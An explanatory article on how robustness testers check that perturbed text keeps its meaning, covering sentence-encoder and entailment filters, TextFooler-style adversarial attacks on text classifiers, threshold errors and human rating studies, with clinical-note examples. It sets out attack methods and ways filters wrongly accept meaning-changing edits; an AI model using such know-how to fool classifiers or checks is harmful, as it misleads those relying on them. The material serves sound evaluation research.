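# Checking that altered text keeps its meaning: similarity and entailment filters in safety-critical domains

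## Why altered text needs a check on its meaning

Robustness testing checks whether a language system still gives the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A tester takes a text with a known correct answer, alters it by misspelling words, swapping in synonyms or rewriting a whole sentence, and runs the system again on the altered version, called a perturbation. If the output changes, the tester records a failure, but that failure is valid only if the perturbation still means what the original meant. Test sets contain thousands of perturbations, so most testers rely on a meaning-preservation filter instead of reading them all. The filter automatically accepts or rejects each perturbation according to whether it appears to keep the original meaning. Most filters use sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors that can be compared by angle, or entailment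 models, which predict whether one text follows from another.

Adversarial attacks come from image classification, where preserving meaning is hardly a problem. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain how text differs from images in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. An attacker can change an image's pixels imperceptibly, and limiting the size of the change is in practice enough to ensure that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Text consists of discrete symbols, readers notice nearly any edit, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one negation word can reverse the sentiment of a review, so counting changed words cannot replace checking the meaning.

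### Perturbations and constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish attacks that substitute characters, substitute synonyms, insert or remove important words, or paraphrase the text. Character edits turn a word into a string that the model does not recognise, and they keep the meaning as long as a human reader can work out the original word. Synonym substitution replaces words one at a time and keeps the meaning only if each synonym fits its context. Paraphrase systems rewrite the whole sentence, and although a true paraphrase keeps the meaning by definition, the sentences these systems produce may not.

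Morris and colleagues also give the definition of a successful attack that this literature had lacked. Let $F$ be the model, $x$ an input that it classifies correctly and $x_{adv}$ a perturbation of $x$. A goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ is true when the output is what the attacker wanted, either any wrong class or one particular class. Each constraint $C_i(x, x_{adv})$ is a yes-or-no condition on the pair of texts. The perturbation is a successful adversarial example when

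$$G(F, x_{adv}) \ \text{ and } \ C_i(x, x_{adv}) \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The constraints fall into four groups: meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The attacker's situation determines which ones apply. Someone who circulates a pirated document must preserve its meaning but can leave the alterations visible, because the readers are complicit.

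This definition has no term for the correct answer to $x_{adv}$. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, $G$ is true whenever the output differs from the original text's label, so only the meaning constraint supports the assumption that this label still applies to the altered text. In practice, that constraint is a computed score with a cut-off, such as a minimum cosine similarity between two sentence vectors. If the score wrongly accepts a pair, the definition can count a failed attack as a success.

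### Meaning and label

A perturbation can preserve a text's meaning, its label, or both. It preserves meaning if the original and altered texts mean the same thing, and it preserves the label if the correct answer to the task stays the same, even if some of the meaning changes. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines the first property over the inputs $(x, x')$ and the second over the correct answers $(y, y')$.

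Keeping a text's meaning and keeping its correct label are separate requirements. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of automatically generated test cases, gives an example of the opposite, in which "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" becomes "I watched the movie at cinema, it was nice". The location changes, but the sentiment is still positive. If the task is instead to decide whether the text supports "I went out for the movie", the correct answer changes from contradiction to entailment. Because the same edit can keep the label for one task and change it for another, a filter that compares only the two texts cannot guarantee that the label is preserved unless it requires the whole meaning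 to stay the same. Even that requirement would not rule out the change from "why" to "wherefore".

Studies of human judgement do not all measure the same property. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a valid example as one that keeps its class label, and asks separately whether readers think the meaning survived. For the attack benchmark *TCAB* (2022), crowd workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 perturbed texts without seeing the originals, and a text passed if the median of five ratings fell on the same side as the original label. *TCAB* calls this a narrow aspect of semantic preservation and warns that broader checks often give much lower rates. Percentages of "valid" perturbations from different studies are therefore comparable only if the raters judged the same property.

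Medical benchmarks sometimes aim to preserve only the label. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) adds a misleading sentence to an exam question, which changes its content, and then has clinicians check whether the original answer is still the best one. It was in 75 of 89 items. In the other 14, a model may be correct to change its answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a stricter check. A language model rewrites question-and-answer pairs in other styles, such as a clinical note or a patient's own words. Some of the answers are wrong and must stay wrong, so a second language model, acting as judge, must fail any rewrite that corrects the medicine, even if it reads like an improvement.

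An edit that changes the correct answer ruins a test only when the answer key stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe a complementary line of tests in which small edits deliberately change the correct answer, and a robust model changes its answer to match.

### False accepts and false rejects

A filter can wrongly pass a text whose meaning changed (a false accept) or wrongly discard one whose meaning stayed the same (a false reject).

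If a filter accepts a text whose meaning has changed (a false accept), a tester may mark a correct answer as an error. Huang and colleagues define a false alarm as a test case $\hat{x}$, made from $x$, for which $gt(\hat{x}) \neq gt(x)$ and $F(\hat{x}) = gt(\hat{x})$, where $gt$ is the true label and $F$ is the software's output. The alteration has changed the correct answer, and the software has given the new one. For example, removing "not" from "I do not like the movie" reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that switches to "positive" is right. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, point out that a sentence may also sit on the border between two sentiments, so that even a slight change justifies a new label. They also cite an earlier survey of adversarial questions in which human readers sometimes changed their answers too.

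Huang and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran four test-generation techniques on five datasets covering sentiment, entailment and duplicate questions. Of the 8,000 resulting test cases, 3,262 produced an apparent error. They sampled 500 of these errors and had three crowd workers judge each one. The workers' label differed from the one the tester expected in 44% of the sample, and the meaning had changed in 71%, so in at least 27% the meaning changed but the label did not. These percentages apply only to apparent errors, where meaning-changing edits are concentrated, and not to all generated texts. One of the four techniques also applied no similarity constraint, so the 44% does not estimate how often any particular filter fails, but it does show that nearly half of the "bugs" such tools report can be false.

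False rejects can hide failures in the system under test. If a filter throws out every rewrite that spells out an abbreviation, the system might fail on all of them and the results would not show it. The main measure usually reported, the attack success rate, is the share of inputs for which a search finds an accepted perturbation that changes the output. It falls when a model becomes more robust, but also when the filter becomes stricter and the model stays the same. Differences in strictness also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack called TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than its predecessor, GeneticAttack, because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's method succeeded on 95.0% of movie reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%.

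### Inside a search, or in front of a test set

Testers put filters in two places, and the same error rate has different consequences in each.

In an attack, the filter limits which texts the search can consider. The software framework *TextAttack* (2020) builds every attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that queries the model and selects promising edits. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all the perturbed texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. The search continues through this space until it finds a text that changes the model's output.

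The other arrangement is to generate a fixed set of rewrites, screen it once, and run every model on those that pass. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, took 200 medical exam-style questions, had a language model write ten variants of each, and screened the 2,000 results for mutual entailment and then by further review before testing 16 models. They explain that without verified rewrites, nobody can distinguish real instability from a legitimate response to a different question. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) screens in a similar way, with a tool for biomedical synonyms followed by a sentence encoder.

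The effect of a filter's errors depends on where the filter is used. Suppose a model is flawless, but 2% of the rewrites a filter accepts have a new correct answer. On a screened test set, the model changes its output on those rewrites, so its average instability is measured as 2% when it should be zero. Alkaeed and colleagues also report a worst-case measure, which marks a question as unstable if any of its variants changes whether the model is correct. With ten variants per question and independent errors, the flawless model would look unstable on $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of questions. An attack that tries 50 accepted candidates per input would "succeed" on $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of inputs. Fifty is a modest number, since in the comparison above TextFooler queried the model about 77 times per review and GeneticAttack more than 3,000 times. A real search also favours edits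 that shift the output, which often change the meaning, rather than drawing candidates at random. An error rate measured on a random sample of rewrites is therefore a poor guide to what the same filter accepts under attack.

### Terse text

A film review of several sentences repeats its verdict, so a reader can often still work it out after one bad substitution. Clinical notes and maintenance records have little of that redundancy. Alkaeed and colleagues contrast a patient who "has" chest pain with one who "denies" it, a one-word difference that may barely change a similarity score. They instruct the rewriting model never to change negation, timing, the side of the body, severity or stage, drugs, doses, numbers or units. Any of these may be a single token in a note, and a clinician may act on it.

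Aviation records are similar in form. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes maintenance work orders as telegraphic and written under time pressure. In the public database of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the analyst's synopsis of an equipment problem has a median length of 19 tokens, compared with 178 for the reporter's own narrative. One of the paper's illustrative entries for a faulty cockpit display reads "Fault isolated to processor assembly; key panel checked serviceable". Changing "serviceable" to "unserviceable" would reverse the technician's finding about the key panel. This edit is hypothetical, and the study examines which record a classifier should read, not perturbations. There is much less direct evidence on filters for aviation than for medicine.

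### A running example

The following note, also constructed, serves as the test case from here on:

> Pt c/o CP, denies SOB. No hx of MI.

The full sentence is "The patient complains of chest pain, denies shortness of breath, and has no history of myocardial infarction (heart attack)." Five rewrites of it test a filter in different ways.

| Rewrite | Text | What changed | Correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
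| A | Patient complains of chest pain, denies shortness of breath. No history of myocardial infarction. | Abbreviations expanded correctly | Accept |
| B | Pt c/o CP, reports SOB. No hx of MI. | An absent symptom is now present | Reject |
| C | Pt c/o CP, denies SOB. Hx of MI. | A past heart attack appears | Reject |
| D | Pt c/o CP, denies SOB. No hx of mitral insufficiency. | "MI" expanded as a leaking heart valve | Reject |
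| E | Pt c/o chest discomfort, denies SOB. No hx of MI. | A broader, vaguer symptom | Depends on the standard |

Rewrite A changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, while B and C each change one word and reverse a clinical fact. A filter that measures word overlap would reject A and accept B and C. Rewrite D is fluent and medically plausible, and only someone who knows what the writer meant by "MI" can tell that it is wrong.

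The label depends on what the system has to do with the note. For a classifier that flags shortness of breath, only B changes the correct answer. For one that flags a previous heart attack, C changes the answer from "no" to "yes", while D leaves the note without an answer. A classifier that flags chest pain should give the same answer for A, B, C and D, and its designers would have to decide about E. The rubric that Alkaeed and colleagues gave their reviewers requires symptoms to stay identical in meaning and specificity, so E probably fails, since "discomfort" is less specific than "pain". A triage tool that sends patients with either complaint for the same heart tracing could accept E without loss.

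## How sentence encoders score similarity

A sentence-encoder filter accepts a perturbed text when the angle between that text's vector and the original's is small enough. Whether a small angle indicates that the texts have the same meaning depends on what the encoder learned in training and where the tester sets the threshold.

### From two texts to one score

TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack mentioned above, uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, describe two versions of it. A filter built on the more accurate version works like this:

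1. The software lowercases the text and splits it into tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. "SOB" in the running example becomes "sob".
2. A transformer, a neural network that relates every token to every other token, gives each one a vector that depends on its context.
3. The encoder adds up the token vectors and divides the sum by the square root of the text's length. This step is called pooling, and it leaves a single vector of 512 numbers however long the text was.
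4. The filter encodes the perturbation in the same way and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$.
5. It accepts the perturbation if the score reaches a preset threshold.

For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

The faster version of the encoder averages the vectors of words and word pairs, then passes the average through a small network. Another common choice is Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which builds on the pretrained transformer BERT. By default, it averages BERT's token vectors.

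Some filters limit the distance between vectors instead of the angle. For vectors of length 1 the two rules are equivalent, as Morris and colleagues show by expanding the square:

$$|u - v|^2 = |u|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v + |v|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

For embeddings of unit length, a minimum cosine of 0.98 is equivalent to a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.2. Cer and colleagues score the angle itself, as $1 - \theta/\pi$, because this worked better on average than the raw cosine. The cosine changes little at small angles, falling only from 1 to 0.98 as the angle widens from 0° to 11.5°.

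### What the encoders learned to place together

Cer and colleagues trained their encoder on several tasks at once. One is to link a sentence to the text around it, using Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. Another is to match a conversational remark to its reply. A third uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,000 sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

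An encoder can do well on the reply task by recognising the topic. *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018) describes a version of this task that trains on shuffled batches of $K$ remark-and-reply pairs. Each reply is the right answer to its own remark and a wrong answer to the other $K-1$. Most of the wrong replies will be about other topics, so training does little to make the encoder separate "the patient denies chest pain" from "the patient reports chest pain", which share a topic.

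Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that a model that learns by predicting words or sentences from their context tends to give antonyms similar vectors, because antonyms occur in the same contexts. "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" can therefore get similar vectors.

Sentence-BERT's training looks better suited to the problem because it uses only labelled pairs, many of them contradictions. Reimers and Gurevych combined SNLI with 430,000 pairs from a second corpus, MultiNLI. Two copies of the network with identical weights each encode one sentence, giving $u$ and $v$. A classifier then multiplies $u$, $v$ and the element-wise difference $|u-v|$ by a matrix of trained weights to predict the label.

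A similarity filter uses the encoder without that classifier. The classifier could learn to recognise contradiction by weighting a few dimensions heavily, but the cosine weights all dimensions equally. Training on contradictions therefore does not guarantee that contradictory sentences will have a low cosine. Reimers and Gurevych also describe an optional second stage that trains the encoder so that the cosine matches human similarity ratings.

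Both kinds of training are much better than none. Across seven datasets of rated sentence pairs, Reimers and Gurevych report these average rank correlations between cosine and human rating, multiplied by 100:

| Sentence vector | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean of BERT's token vectors, no further training | 54.8 |
| Mean of GloVe vectors, an older set of fixed word vectors | 61.3 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.2 |
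| Sentence-BERT (large), trained on inference labels | 76.6 |

### What the similarity ratings reward

The ratings come from a research task called semantic textual similarity. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), a shared competition on the task, uses a scale from 0 to 5. A pair scores 5 if the sentences mean the same thing, 4 if only unimportant details differ, and 3 if important information differs or is missing. It scores 2 if the sentences are not equivalent but share some details, 1 if they are only on the same topic, and 0 if their meanings do not overlap.

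So a pair of sentences can score above 0 for sharing a topic, even if they agree on nothing. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) reprints the raters' guide with its examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" describe opposite movements but receive 0.4. *MedSTS* (2018) uses the same scale for clinical data. Two clinical experts rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and their average score became the reference. Under these rules, rewrite B of the running note, which changes "denies SOB" to "reports SOB", would reasonably get a 3, because one important fact differs and everything else matches.

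That rating is not wrong, and a threshold of 0.9 would still reject B even if an encoder reproduced the scale perfectly. But a correlation with the ratings is little evidence of how close real encoders come to this, because it covers the whole range from unrelated to identical. A model can score well by separating unrelated pairs from related ones, even if it badly orders the pairs near the top, where almost all perturbations of one or two words fall.

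An encoder also has to summarise each sentence without access to the other. A cross-encoder instead processes both sentences together. After the same two stages of training, the large cross-encoder in Reimers and Gurevych's comparison scored 88.8 on the standard similarity benchmark and the large Sentence-BERT scored 86.1. The gap was wider on unfamiliar material. On pairs of arguments from online debates, the smaller cross-encoder and Sentence-BERT scored 74.8 and 74.1 when the training data covered the same topics, but 57.2 and 50.7 on a topic left out of training. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that a cross-encoder can compare the sentences word by word, whereas an encoder must map each unfamiliar sentence to the right vector on its own. They did not test clinical shorthand, but it is also unfamiliar to an encoder trained on image captions and general prose.

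Separate encoding is popular because it is fast. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million comparisons. Reimers and Gurevych put the time for this search at 65 hours with BERT and about five seconds with Sentence-BERT. A meaning-preservation filter needs far fewer comparisons because it compares each rewrite only with its source. At BERT's speed in that search, a cross-encoder would need about ten seconds to check 2,000 rewrites, the number Alkaeed and colleagues screened.

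### TextFooler's search and its two constraints

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can query a model and read its confidence scores but cannot look inside it. The attack first ranks the words of the text $X$ by how much the model depends on them. It deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records the fall in confidence in the correct label $Y$:

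$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

If the deletion flips the prediction, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The attack then works down the ranking and tries to replace one word at a time.

For each word, the attack collects up to 50 neighbours, drops those with a different part of speech, and tries each of the rest in the text. The sentence encoder scores each result, and the attack discards candidates below the threshold. If any remaining candidates change the model's prediction, the attack keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word. The ranking directs the search towards the words that decide the label, and in a short text a poor synonym for one of these words often damages the meaning most.

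TextFooler picks replacement words from the original word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors have the weakness that Herel and colleagues describe, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, and TextFooler requires a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. Even so, a close neighbour may not fit the sentence. Morris and colleagues show TextFooler turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

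Many later studies run TextFooler through the TextAttack library, whose version differs from the published description in several ways.

| Setting | Jin and colleagues' description | TextAttack's version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine between words | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Part of speech | Same as the original word | Same, or a noun for a verb and vice versa |
| Sentence score | Cosine, threshold not given as a number | Angular similarity of at least 0.8408 |
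| Text scored | The whole sentence | A 15-word window around the changed word |
| Compared with | The source text in the prose, the current text in the algorithm | The previous text |

A comment in TextAttack's code explains the first row: the paper gives 0.7, but the released TextFooler code and some test results point to 0.5. By the distance identity above, a cosine of 0.7 allows word vectors of length 1 to lie 0.77 apart, and a cosine of 0.5 allows a distance of 1. GeneticAttack used a minimum cosine of 0.75, equivalent to a maximum squared distance of 0.5. A word constraint of 0.5 can therefore mean TextFooler's minimum cosine or GeneticAttack's maximum squared distance.

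### A missing division by pi

The 0.8408 threshold comes from a programming mistake. According to the same comment, the TextFooler code was meant to compute angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$, but left out the division by $\pi$ and computed $1 - \theta$, with a threshold of 0.5. TextAttack uses the correct formula and sets the threshold to $1 - 0.5/\pi = 0.8408$ to reproduce TextFooler's behaviour.

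A reader who knows only that the threshold was "0.5" could take it in three ways.

| Reading of "at least 0.5" | Widest angle accepted | Cosine at that angle |
|---|---|---|
| Angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$ | 90° | 0 |
| Cosine | 60° | 0.5 |
| The code's formula, $1 - \theta$ | 28.6° | 0.878 |

The mistake made the filter stricter. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have let through any perturbation whose vector was within 90 degrees of the original's, which is a very weak constraint.

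It also makes the similarity scores in the original paper hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.65 for TextFooler's attack on BERT with film reviews. That corresponds to an angle of about 49° if it is a cosine, but about 20° (a cosine of 0.94) if it came from the formula without pi. Anyone comparing a newer attack with that 0.65 would need to know which formula produced it.

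### Short texts and moving references

TextAttack's general code for sentence-encoder constraints has an optional window. If a tester sets one, the code encodes only the words around the latest change in each text. A second option assigns a score of 1 to any text with fewer words than the window. The TextFooler recipe uses both options with a 15-word window, so its sentence-encoder constraint never rejects a text of fewer than 15 words.

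The "riveting" sentence above has 13 words, counting from "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver". All five rewrites of the running note are also under 15 words, so this filter would accept them all without computing an angle, including the correct full expansion in rewrite A, the reversed symptom, the invented heart attack and the wrong disease. TextFooler could not produce all of these rewrites, because "no", "not" and "without" are on its list of words that it never replaces. "Denies" is not on the list, so only the word-vector and part-of-speech checks could stop the search from producing rewrite B.

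The similarity score also depends on which text the candidate is compared with. According to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, a constraint can compare each candidate with either the original text or the most recent version. The TextFooler recipe uses the most recent version, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does. Earlier replacements then appear in both texts, so the score measures only the effect of the newest one.

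Small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Ignoring the window, each step may turn the vector by up to 28.6°. If successive steps all turned it the same way, two would reach 57° and three would reach 86°, where the cosine is 0.07. Three steps is realistic because the film reviews average 20 words and the attack on BERT changed 16.7% of them. Actual drift is probably much smaller, since separate edits seldom push in the same direction, but this constraint does not prevent large drift. Comparing each new version with the original text, which is the library's default, would prevent it.

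### Later settings

Attacks that followed TextFooler changed the threshold, the encoder or both. Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. They chose these values by asking people about meaning. Herel and colleagues replaced the encoder with their Semantics-Preserving-Encoder, which averages the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on tasks such as entailment, sentiment, emotion and sorting programming questions. They accept altered text if its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.95.

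| Filter | Encoder | Minimum cosine | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack's default | Chosen by the user | 0.80 | 36.9° |
| TextFooler in TextAttack | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.878 | 28.6° |
| Herel and colleagues | Average of seven classifiers | 0.95 | 18.2° |
| TFAdjusted | BERT, trained on inference labels and similarity ratings | 0.98 | 11.5° |

The same angle can be stricter for one encoder than for another, because each encoder spreads sentences out differently. An angle of 11.5° might cover most one-word edits in one vector space and very few in another. The value 0.98 applies to the BERT encoder that Morris and colleagues used when they collected their ratings, and a tester has no evidence that it suits the Universal Sentence Encoder. Herel and colleagues' encoder is also limited by its training tasks. Training on sentiment labels pushes it to separate "good" from "bad",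 but nothing comparable teaches it that "denies" and "reports" are opposites in a medical history.

TFAdjusted's word-level constraint blocks more attacks than its sentence encoder does. Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time and attacked BERT again. On film reviews from the MR dataset, the attack success rate was 10.6% with all constraints, 28.7% without the sentence encoder and 52.9% without the word-vector threshold. On the much longer IMDB reviews, the corresponding rates were 13.9%, 45.0% and 87.1%. A method that rewrites whole sentences has no matched word pairs to check, so a filter of this kind has to rely on the sentence score alone.

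### One threshold at different lengths

A fixed threshold is also stricter on short texts than on long ones. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens and its vector $u$ is the mean of their vectors, so that their sum is $nu$. Replacing one token shifts the sum by a vector $d$. If $d$ is at right angles to $u$, the new sum has length $\sqrt{n^2|u|^2 + |d|^2}$, and its component along $u$ is still $n|u|$. The cosine between the old and new vectors is the ratio of the two:

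$$\cos\theta = \frac{n|u|}{\sqrt{n^2|u|^2 + |d|^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{|d|}{n|u|}\right)^2}}.$$

The same formula holds if the encoder divides the sum by $\sqrt{n}$, because rescaling a vector does not change its direction. Taking $|d|/|u| = 2$ gives:

| Tokens in the text | Cosine after one replacement | Ruling at a threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.928 | Reject |
| 10 | 0.981 | Accept |
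| 40 | 0.999 | Accept |

Each row has the same replacement, with the same effect on meaning. In the 40-token text, four such replacements would pass together if they all shifted the sum in the same direction, and sixteen would pass if their shifts were at right angles to one another.

This is an idealisation. In a real transformer, changing one word alters the vectors of all the others, and a well-trained encoder could respond strongly to a single important word in a long text. The figures also depend on how closely the token vectors align. If they all had equal length and were orthogonal, replacing one with another such vector would give a cosine of $(n-1)/n$. The cosine would still rise with length, but a threshold of 0.98 would reject the edit in any text of fewer than 50 tokens, rather than fewer than about 10.

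A window removes most of this effect for long documents. With a 15-token window, the first formula gives 0.991 whether the document has 40 words or 4,000. However, the filter then does not check the rest of the document, including any earlier sentence that the new word contradicts. At TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878, the filter would reject a single replacement in a 15-token window only if it shifted the sum by more than eight times the length of $u$.

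### Whether a small angle means shared content

All these settings assume that texts with close vectors have similar content. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested a version of that assumption on four pretrained transformers. They represented each sentence by the mean of its token vectors, by the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and by the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between these representations, then trained simple classifiers on each for 216 tasks covering word forms, syntax, meaning, discourse and reasoning. If closeness reflects shared information, representations that lie close together should perform similarly on the tasks.

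Nastase and Merlo found that the cosine similarity between a model's sentence representations did not predict whether they would perform alike. For RoBERTa, all three representations were close together, yet their results differed widely. For Electra, the mean vector and the special-token vector were almost at right angles, yet they performed about equally well. In a further experiment, they trained a model to recognise a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of Electra vector and tested it on the others. It still worked, so the nearly perpendicular vectors carried the same information in a form the model could use. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine similarity does not measure.

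The result bears on filters only indirectly. Nastase and Merlo compared different vectors for the same sentence, whereas a filter compares one kind of vector across two sentences. Their models also were not trained for sentence similarity, and Reimers and Gurevych's correlations show how much that training improves the cosine. The finding does fit how Sentence-BERT is trained, because its classifier can weight the dimensions differently and a filter's cosine cannot. An encoder's vectors may therefore reflect the change from "denies" to "reports" and still have a cosine above the threshold.

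## How similarity thresholds compare with human judgement

Since 2019, several research teams have shown people altered texts that similarity filters accepted and asked whether the meaning had stayed the same. The first results suggested that the filters worked, but most later results did not, partly because the teams asked different questions.

### The wording of the question

Jin and colleagues gave human judges 200 of TextFooler's successful perturbations, 100 of film reviews and 100 of texts from the entailment dataset SNLI. The judges compared each one with its original and marked it as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. When these answers were scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the film reviews averaged 0.91 and the SNLI texts 0.86. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that readers saw little difference between the original and altered texts.

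Morris and colleagues think raters shouldn't be asked whether two passages are "similar", because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word changes the meaning. Instead, they asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The workers saw both passages side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples at random and collected ten ratings of each. They proposed that a perturbation should average at least 4 ("agree") to count as preserving meaning.

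TextFooler's perturbations averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. On film reviews alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to 0–1, well below Jin and colleagues' 0.91. The comparison is rough because the two teams attacked different models and used different scales, but the wording probably explains much of the gap.

In a trial run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context. They also suspect that people comparing two long documents skip over the details, so they showed only a short window of text around each changed word.

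Raters disagree even when the question is clear. In Morris and colleagues' study, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers. An average rating of 4 can therefore include several raters who thought the meaning had changed.

### Thresholds set from ratings

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They showed workers pairs of words, asked whether swapping one for the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and set the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9. With that constraint, they ran the attack at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 examples at each. They chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, also checks every candidate's grammar with LanguageTool.

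| Dataset | Mean rating, TextFooler | Mean rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

One film review praises "some clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "some clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits", which is closer in meaning but still odd. In a random sample of ten reviews, including this one, TextFooler fooled the classifier nine times and TFAdjusted only once.

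The paper's abstract also reports that 38% of perturbations introduced grammatical errors. This figure is not the share that changed the meaning.

The grammar checker mattered little. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate by less than two percentage points on each of five datasets, far less than removing either similarity threshold did. Chiang and Lee (2022) offer an explanation in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They took 1,039 news items that LanguageTool had passed as correct and made an average of 4.37 verbs in each ungrammatical. LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

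Chiang and Lee also found that a word's inflected forms tend to have higher cosine similarity to it than its true synonyms do. Raising the word threshold therefore favours changing a word's ending over replacing the word, and the grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. One of TFAdjusted's successful attacks changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". Raters approve because the meaning barely changes, but an attack made up of such edits mostly tests a classifier's robustness to odd inflections.

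The 0.98 threshold is specific to one BERT encoder, and it comes from review text and from perturbations that had already passed the 0.9 word threshold. Morris and colleagues have no ratings of texts that passed the sentence threshold alone. Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds also reject many substitutions that their own workers accepted at lower scores. Part of the fall in attack success must then come from false rejects, which Morris and colleagues did not count.

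### The same kind of score with different candidates

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate 100 single-word substitutions, shown in context, from each of four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. PWWS takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to predict words that fit the sentence. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a survey of 378 participants that covered nine attacks on sentiment classifiers, including these four.

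| Attack | Minimum sentence cosine | Substitutions rated above 5 out of 7 | Altered texts given the original label | Mean meaning preservation (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | None | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 0.936 | 3% | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The third column comes from Hauser and colleagues, and the last two from the survey. The attacks rank in the same order in both studies, and BAE, which has the strictest sentence threshold, ranks last. BERT suggests words that fit the sentence, but many of them change its meaning, and the sentence encoder lets too many of these through. TextFooler instead starts from word vectors that already keep antonyms apart.

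Across all 400 substitutions that Hauser and colleagues' workers rated in context, those with higher sentence scores were more likely to be valid. But a threshold that works acceptably on one source of candidates can fail on another.

Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder more directly by replacing between one and ten words in news items with synonyms, antonyms, inflected forms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the score at roughly 0.8 or above, while many attacks use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them, and other encoders gave similar results.

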